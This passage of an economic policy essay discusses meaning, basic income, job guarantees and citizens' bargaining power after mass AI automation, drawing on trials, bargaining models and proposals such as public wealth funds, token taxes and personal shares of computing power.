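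Basic income is essential to Danaher's proposal, because destitute people cannot pursue their own idea of a good life. He opens his argument with young Japanese recluses, whose withdrawal from work and school he takes as a symptom of a harsh system and, more controversially, as a hint of a solution. But the recluses also show the danger of the proposal, since a government could not easily tell from outside whether someone who stayed at home with a screen was flourishing or had given up.

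### Why more income may not bring more meaning

Stevenson is more concerned with what people would lose. Across countries, life satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income grows by a given percentage. If AI doubled everyone's income, people would probably become more satisfied, other things being equal. But people in richer countries are less likely to find meaning in life. Stevenson cites research by Oishi and Diener in which religion accounted for this difference. She concludes that income by itself does little for meaning, not that it does harm.

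Stevenson's main historical comparison is with housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners saved women much labour, but at first standards also rose. In 1965, American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together did in 2011. As the work became less necessary, many women felt it no longer had a point. Stevenson expects AI to follow a similar course, with more demanding work at first and a loss of purpose later. She wants society to give more recognition to roles outside the market, such as carer, neighbour, mentor and volunteer.

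The comparison is useful but offers limited encouragement, because people who lost their jobs to AI after mass automation could not find a new purpose in paid work, as many women did after losing theirs at home. The share of American women in the labour force rose from less than a third to 60 per cent by the end of the twentieth century. Stevenson discusses the feminist writer Germaine Greer, who objected to measuring women's worth by their careers. But Greer's alternative, a society that values people regardless of what they produce, has no large-scale precedent in this history.

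In her reply, Marinescu points out that women's life satisfaction fell over several decades even as their incomes rose. Because this happened to both working mothers and mothers at home, she suspects the cause was a new norm that women should have both a successful career and a successful family. If so, a government that promoted new roles too energetically could make people feel they were failing at those as well.

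Marinescu also notes that nothing pushes people towards their *ikigai* the way wages push them towards work every day. She does not design a mechanism to do this, but a government could give everyone vouchers to spend only on other people's classes, performances or care. Providers would then learn whether anyone wanted what they offered, which the French job companies struggle to learn without sales. But some would learn that nobody did, and the reward might weaken the interest of people who had enjoyed the activity for its own sake.

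Marinescu's example of a good life is the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care. She argues that his attitude matters more than the particular job. This is plausible, but the toilets do need cleaning and other people benefit. Danaher uses the term "severance problem" for the loss of this link between what people do and what happens in the world. A government can help people to be more attentive and generous, but it can't make a task necessary by praising it.

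### Whether a government could stay neutral

Susskind separates the problem of how people would get an income after mass automation from the problem of how they would find meaning. A basic income and a job guarantee both solve the income problem. Which is better for meaning depends on whether work gives people meaning they could not find elsewhere, and supporters of each policy often assume an answer without saying so.

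Susskind doubts that the link between work and meaning is the same for everyone. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only a quarter of people mentioned their job when asked what made life meaningful. Views of work have also changed over time. Ancient Thebes, for example, barred people from office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. Susskind is also reasonably cautious about today's evidence, because it comes from societies built around work, and people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing.

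He then argues that mass automation would make it very hard for a government to remain neutral about how people should live. Today a government can leave people to choose between work and other activities, because the market supplies jobs. If the market stopped supplying them, a government that created jobs would favour work, and one that did not would favour family, community and leisure.

Susskind is right that policy cannot be neutral in its effects, but a government could still aim for a weaker neutrality in its reasons. It could offer jobs because many citizens asked for them, just as it builds football pitches without claiming that football is the best way to live. Susskind thinks even this would fail, because nobody can make a full case for either a basic income or a job guarantee without some view of a good life. Providing a basic income along with voluntary jobs could reduce the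 problem, but the government would still have to decide how much to spend on each, and people who liked neither would pay for both.

### What companies and politicians proposed in 2026

Most of the prominent proposals deal with income first. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for the US government with three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and an "unprecedented" level. For the highest level, it lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways to share company equity, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was then 4.3 per cent, below the first level.

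OpenAI pays more attention to what people would do. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. *The Participation Economy* (2026), also from OpenAI, argues that AI agents will let people take on projects that used to need more capital or specialist help. This might help the people in the cash trial who became interested in starting a business but didn't start one. But if agents can do most of a project, they also make it easier for everyone else to offer the same thing.

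OpenAI has also written that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing. Both companies sell the technology they expect to disrupt work, so they have a commercial interest in making the disruption look manageable.

Politicians have concentrated on money too. Brookings, an American think tank, describes proposals for public wealth funds, more generous unemployment insurance and taxes on companies' use of AI. Elected officials or candidates back some of these. France's law to make its job scheme permanent does more to provide work, but it is for people who are unemployed today.

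Anthropic has also committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of promising policies, WBOC reports. One useful trial would give every participant a secure income for many years and offer a random half of them a place in an organised activity, with no extra pay. Existing studies compare work with cash, or cash with very little, so none shows what organised activity adds for people who already have enough money.

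### Whether other institutions could replace work

Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that in the long run society could find better ways to provide what people now get from jobs. They point to retirement, which on average makes people happier, whereas unemployment makes them miserable. They think governments should present the end of work as something humanity has earned, much as retirees feel they have earned their rest. New customs and institutions would have to supply identity, companionship and structure.

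Evidence from the Baltimore volunteers and from unemployed Germans who retired supports parts of this conjecture, but the volunteers were helping children who needed it, and the Germans had spent many years in the pension system. The conjecture is most convincing for routine and company, which a well-run club can provide, and least convincing for the feeling of being needed, which requires that other people want something from you that they can't get as well from a machine.

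Korinek and Juelfs accept that the change may take a generation, because parents have long taught their children to value hard work. Until then, they think governments may need to support jobs for people who want them. This would cost more than moving straight to a basic income, since governments would be paying for jobs while also building up the activities meant to replace them. But it would let people try those activities before giving up their jobs, which the workers of Marienthal could not do when their factory closed.

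## What bargaining power would people keep if their labour were not needed?

People would keep very little power over private employers, because an employer with a cheap machine to do the work has no reason to offer anyone good terms. A guaranteed job or income would let people refuse bad terms, but it would come from the government, so they would need power over the government instead. Votes, courts and organised groups give some of that power even to people who don't work. Nobody knows how much of it would last under a government that did not need its people's labour, taxes or military service.

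### Pay talks with and without a machine

A worker's strength in pay talks depends largely on their outside option, the best they can get if the talks fail. In Nash bargaining, a standard economic model, the worker and the employer share the surplus, which is what they jointly gain from a deal over their outside options. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100, the employer has nobody else to do the job, and the government guarantees the worker an equally pleasant job that pays 40. The surplus is then 60. If they split it equally, the worker gets 40 plus 30, a wage of 70. If the guaranteed job pays 60, the surplus falls to 40 and the wage rises to 80.

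Now suppose a machine can do the same work for 50, so the employer will not pay a person more than that. With a guaranteed job paying 40, only 10 is left to share, and the wage falls to 45. With a guaranteed job paying 60, no wage suits both sides, and the employer uses the machine.

| Guaranteed job pays | No machine | Machine costs 50 | Machine costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hired at 70 | Hired at 45 | Not hired, takes the guaranteed job at 40 |
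| 60 | Hired at 80 | Not hired, takes the guaranteed job at 60 | Not hired, takes the guaranteed job at 60 |

With the machine at 50, the worker who is not hired ends up with 60, more than the 45 they would have earned under the lower guarantee. A generous guarantee still protects people, but the government pays for all of it. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner argue that a public job sets a minimum for private pay and conditions even if nobody takes it. India's rural job scheme is consistent with this, because most of the gain from improving it came through private employers. But in the last column of the table, the guarantee no longer affects any private wage.

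A basic income works differently because people keep it when they take a job. If it pays 40 and there is no guaranteed job, the worker has 40 without the private job and 40 plus the wage with it. Taking the job therefore adds only the wage, so an equal split of the 100 gives a wage of 50, the same as with no basic income. But this assumes an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. In practice, someone with a little money to live on can wait longer for a better offer, which should push wages up.

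Bernhard and colleagues, who ran the German cash trial, show that a large basic income could instead weaken workers' bargaining power. People with plenty of money may care more about good colleagues or interesting tasks, which they can get only from a job. They then lose more by turning a job down, so employers can offer them less. In theory, therefore, a basic income could strengthen either side.

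The trial found no sign of a shift in either direction. Recipients said they would accept a pay cut of 10.6 per cent before quitting, compared with 10.8 per cent in the control group. Both groups expected to need about the same time to find a similar job. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that recipients, not their employers, benefited from the money. These results are weak evidence of what would happen if a whole workforce could afford to hold out together.

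Kasy and Lehner also think a basic income is unlikely to lower wages, because it could do so only by making people's outside options worse or leading more people to look for work. They are more concerned about benefits that go only to people with jobs. If the government pays 40 to anyone in a private job and nothing to others, the total value of a deal to the worker and employer rises from 100 to 140. An equal split gives each of them 70, so the employer pays the worker only 30 and the government pays the other 40. The employer's profit rises from 50 to 70, so half of the benefit goes to the employer. An income that depended on contributing could have the same flaw if a private job counted as a contribution.

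Except for those that include a machine, these calculations all assume that the employer gets nothing if the talks fail. Unions rely on this when they strike. Once machines can replace the strikers cheaply, a union can still embarrass a company but can no longer stop production.

### Why a basic income would not slow automation

Workers will keep some of this bargaining power for as long as employers need them, so the pace of automation matters. *The AI Layoff Trap* examines whether competing companies automate too fast for their own good, because laid-off workers buy less. In the paper's illustrative example, a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same task for 30, saving the firm 70. The laid-off worker finds other income of 30 and would have spent half of the lost 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated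 loses only 5 of that.

The firm therefore gains 65 by automating, before the cost of fitting AI into its work, while the industry as a whole gains 35. In the paper's example, each further task is harder to automate, and firms automate 65 per cent of tasks when 35 per cent would bring them the highest total profits. A basic income does not change the gain from automating, because it increases every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits does not change the decision either, because it takes the same share in both cases. A tax of 30 on each automated task would correct the problem by reducing the firm's gain to 35, the same as the industry's.

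The result concerns a basic income that everyone receives. Payments only to people who lost their jobs would replace some of the lost spending, so automation would reduce the industry's sales by less. But firms would automate slightly more, because each would lose fewer sales by doing so. The model leaves out many effects of a tax, such as the cost of collecting it. Still, it is probably right that a government relying on basic income alone would make the loss of work easier to bear but would not delay it.

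### Why governments might stop responding to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve people partly because they depend on them to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

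If AI systems did all this work, governments would lose much of that reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. Governments could predict and stop protests more easily, and would lose less by ignoring them. This could happen without an AI system rebelling or a politician planning it, since each government might adopt AI because it is cheaper or because a rival country has done so.

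In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about investment. If a child's schooling costs $100,000 and later brings in $200,000 of extra tax, even a selfish government will pay for it. If the child will never earn a wage, the government gets nothing back. They therefore suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue, and a large rise would be a warning sign. They add that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

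Both arguments draw on the oil states, where the evidence that oil money protects rulers is suggestive but disputed. A ruler's need for labour is also not enough to give people power, since medieval lords and slave owners depended completely on other people's work. Workers gained power when they could refuse to work, or leave, without being killed or starved. Labour is therefore better seen as one of several sources of power, and it works best alongside legal rights.

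Some rulers provide for their people even when they don't need their labour. Drago and Laine cite research by Eibl and Hertog on two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers can take back what they gave, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They conclude that autocracies would probably neglect their people after mass automation, and that democracy is likely to be necessary to prevent this.

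A basic income would solve poverty but could further weaken people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens now have some economic leverage over the state, because it needs their taxes. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, it would have economic leverage over them. A government could threaten to withhold payments from its critics, and people with no prospect of a job would find it hard to defy the threat. This is another reason for caution about making an income conditional on contributing, because officials with the power to stop payments could use it to punish disloyalty.

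### Would keeping people at work preserve their power?

A strike gives workers bargaining power only if someone else needs their work, so keeping people motivated and employed might not preserve their influence. If a million people in guaranteed jobs each earned $100 a day for producing $20 worth of services, a one-day unpaid strike would save the government $100 million and deprive the public of $20 million worth of services. The government could let the strike continue until the strikers gave up.

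A strike by carers would do more harm, at least to the people they look after. But the threat would be weak if machines could take over within a day, and if they couldn't, the carers' labour would still be needed. Highly motivated workers would have no more bargaining power than idle ones if nobody needed their labour.

Jobs might still help people to organise, since colleagues meet every day and can compare complaints. In Marienthal, people read fewer political newspapers after the factory closed. But if the state guaranteed jobs by employing people itself, it could dismiss or move anyone who organised against it. Clubs and unions that fund themselves would be safer from that kind of pressure.

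A few jobs, including those of soldiers, police officers, judges, election officials and auditors, are different because the people in them can refuse to carry out an order. Keeping people in these jobs would do more for everyone's bargaining power than creating millions of jobs to keep people busy. But human judges may make more mistakes than machines, and a human army may be weaker than an automated one. The people in these jobs might also use their power for themselves, as military officers do when they stage coups.

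### Votes, courts and the power of pensioners

Many people already have political power without working, and pensioners are the clearest example. Campbell (2003) found in *How Policies Make Citizens* that the growth of Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people into the country's most politically active age group. The pension gave them money, free time and a shared interest in defending it. When politicians proposed cuts, pensioners wrote letters and voted in large numbers. The effect was strongest among low-income pensioners, who depended most on the pension.

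Dependence on the state therefore does not always make people weak. But Campbell also found that Americans on means-tested welfare took part in politics even less than their low incomes would suggest, and attributed this to the demeaning process of proving that they qualified. If this holds more widely, a basic income paid to everyone as a right could create a powerful group of voters, but attaching intrusive checks to it could discourage the same people from voting.

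Pensioners' power rests partly on labour, past and present. They paid contributions for decades, so they can say they earned their pensions, which someone who had never worked could not. Younger workers also have a reason to support them, because they expect to draw pensions themselves. After mass automation, this shared interest might become stronger, since everyone would receive the income at once. But people's claim to it would be weaker without a history of work, unless they came to see a share of the proceeds as theirs by right.

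The more serious doubt is whether votes would still count. A vote has force because officials accept the result, courts uphold it, and soldiers and police do not help a losing government stay in power. Pensioners do not need to strike, but they rely on the people who now do these jobs being able to refuse an unlawful order. Those people have this power because the government needs their labour, and they would lose it if the government automated their jobs.

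Norway's democracy has coped well with oil money, but its government still needs people to teach, treat patients, pay income tax and defend the country, so Norway has never had to rely on institutions alone. Public anger is not a dependable substitute for the bargaining power that comes from labour either, since Jacobs's survey provides little evidence that a threat to meaningful work pushes people towards populist parties.

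### What could replace the power to withhold work

Most proposals to make up for the bargaining power people would lose with their labour would give them money. Fewer would give them something they could withhold. Governments could reverse some of the proposals much more easily than others.

| Proposal | What people would get | What they could withhold | What a government would have to do to reverse it |
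|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in each person's own name | Dividends and votes in companies | Their votes, if they acted together | Take people's property |
| Public wealth fund | A yearly payment or public services | Nothing | Change the payment rules |
| Tax on AI use | A rebate or public services | Nothing | Change the tax or the budget |
| Personal share of computing power | Rent or free use of AI | Part of the power that AI runs on | Override the controls on the chips |

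Broad share ownership has the advantage that courts already protect property, but its weakness is that people sell their shares. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. Some Kuwaitis also sold their right to buy shares in new companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from raising money when they needed it. Each owner would still have only a tiny vote, so small shareholders would need an organisation to vote together, much as workers needed unions.

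Giving employees shares in their own company would reach fewer people, because it leaves out anyone who has never had a job. *The AI Layoff Trap* calculates that employee shares would narrow, but not close, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for firms collectively. Firms also have no reason to share profits voluntarily. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back only about 7 cents in sales.

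Public wealth funds spread ownership without relying on individuals to keep their shares. Drago and Laine value Norway's fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway aims to spend 3 per cent of the fund a year, which would come to about $9,000 per person. At that rate, a fund would need $1 million per person to pay each of them $30,000 a year, so a country that wanted to live off a fund would have to start early or give it a large stake in AI companies. The government would still control the money. Alaska's governor halved the yearly dividend from the state's fund in 2016, although residents had strongly supported the dividend.

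Taxes on AI use could raise money sooner. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on tokens, the small chunks of text that companies use to measure and bill the use of language models. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe ten cents for each dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If it could not, it would apply a standard rate or inspect the system. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

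Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses that buy AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents would therefore pay no tax on those agents, so the tax would not slow automation as a tax on automated tasks would. If customers lived on a basic income, any tax that AI companies passed on in higher prices would come out of money the government had just paid out. The companies would bear only the part they could not pass on. The tax may still be useful, but it would give the public no bargaining power over the government that spent the revenue.

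*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a tax on AI services, with rebates, and a key for each person to a share of the country's computing power. It compares the ability to withhold that share to workers' ability to withhold labour. If 30 per cent of people refused to let anyone use their share, the economy would lose 30 per cent of the computing power the scheme covered. This would badly hurt companies and governments, unlike a strike by people whose jobs were created to keep them occupied.

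Of the four proposals, only this one comes close to recreating the bargaining power workers would lose, but it works only if nobody can bypass the keys. Whoever controlled the data centres might override the keys, or build new centres outside the scheme or abroad. People who needed the rent could not withhold their share for long, although a secure basic income would support them as a strike fund does. Many people would probably sign long contracts to rent out their share and forget about it. No country has tried the idea, so it would need testing before people could rely on it.

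### What would have to come before mass automation

All these proposals would take something from people who own AI companies or control governments. Workers can demand that today because they can stop production and because governments depend on taxes from wages. If their labour were no longer needed, they could only ask for it. This is why Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

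People may feel little urgency to use their bargaining power while they still have it. In a simplified simulation presented by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. If something similar happened, workers would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their leverage. Most American adults still had a job in late 2026, so they still have time to bargain, but good wages would not be evidence that their leverage will last.

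Drago and Laine want to lengthen the period by developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In April 2025 they thought this would keep people competitive for at least a few years. They also want many people to own and control AI by the time human work loses its value. Because powerful AI in many hands could help criminals and terrorists, Drago and Laine would first build defences, such as better checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. They also want to bring institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful.

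Elections, independent courts and human control of the police and army probably matter most in the early stages of automation, because they determine whether people can defend everything else. A country could then give people a share of the proceeds from automation in a form that is hard to take back, such as property in their own names or a minimum payment guaranteed by the constitution. Tax rates matter less early on, since a working democracy can change them later.

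Fixing the details too early is also risky. A constitutional guarantee of revenue from tokens would be of little use if companies stopped billing by the token. But a payment that politicians can change every year gives weak protection, as Alaskans found. A reasonable compromise would be for the constitution to guarantee people a minimum share of national income and leave the method of collecting it to ordinary law. Unions could start smaller by asking for permanent shares in place of part of a pay rise, while employers still have a reason to negotiate.
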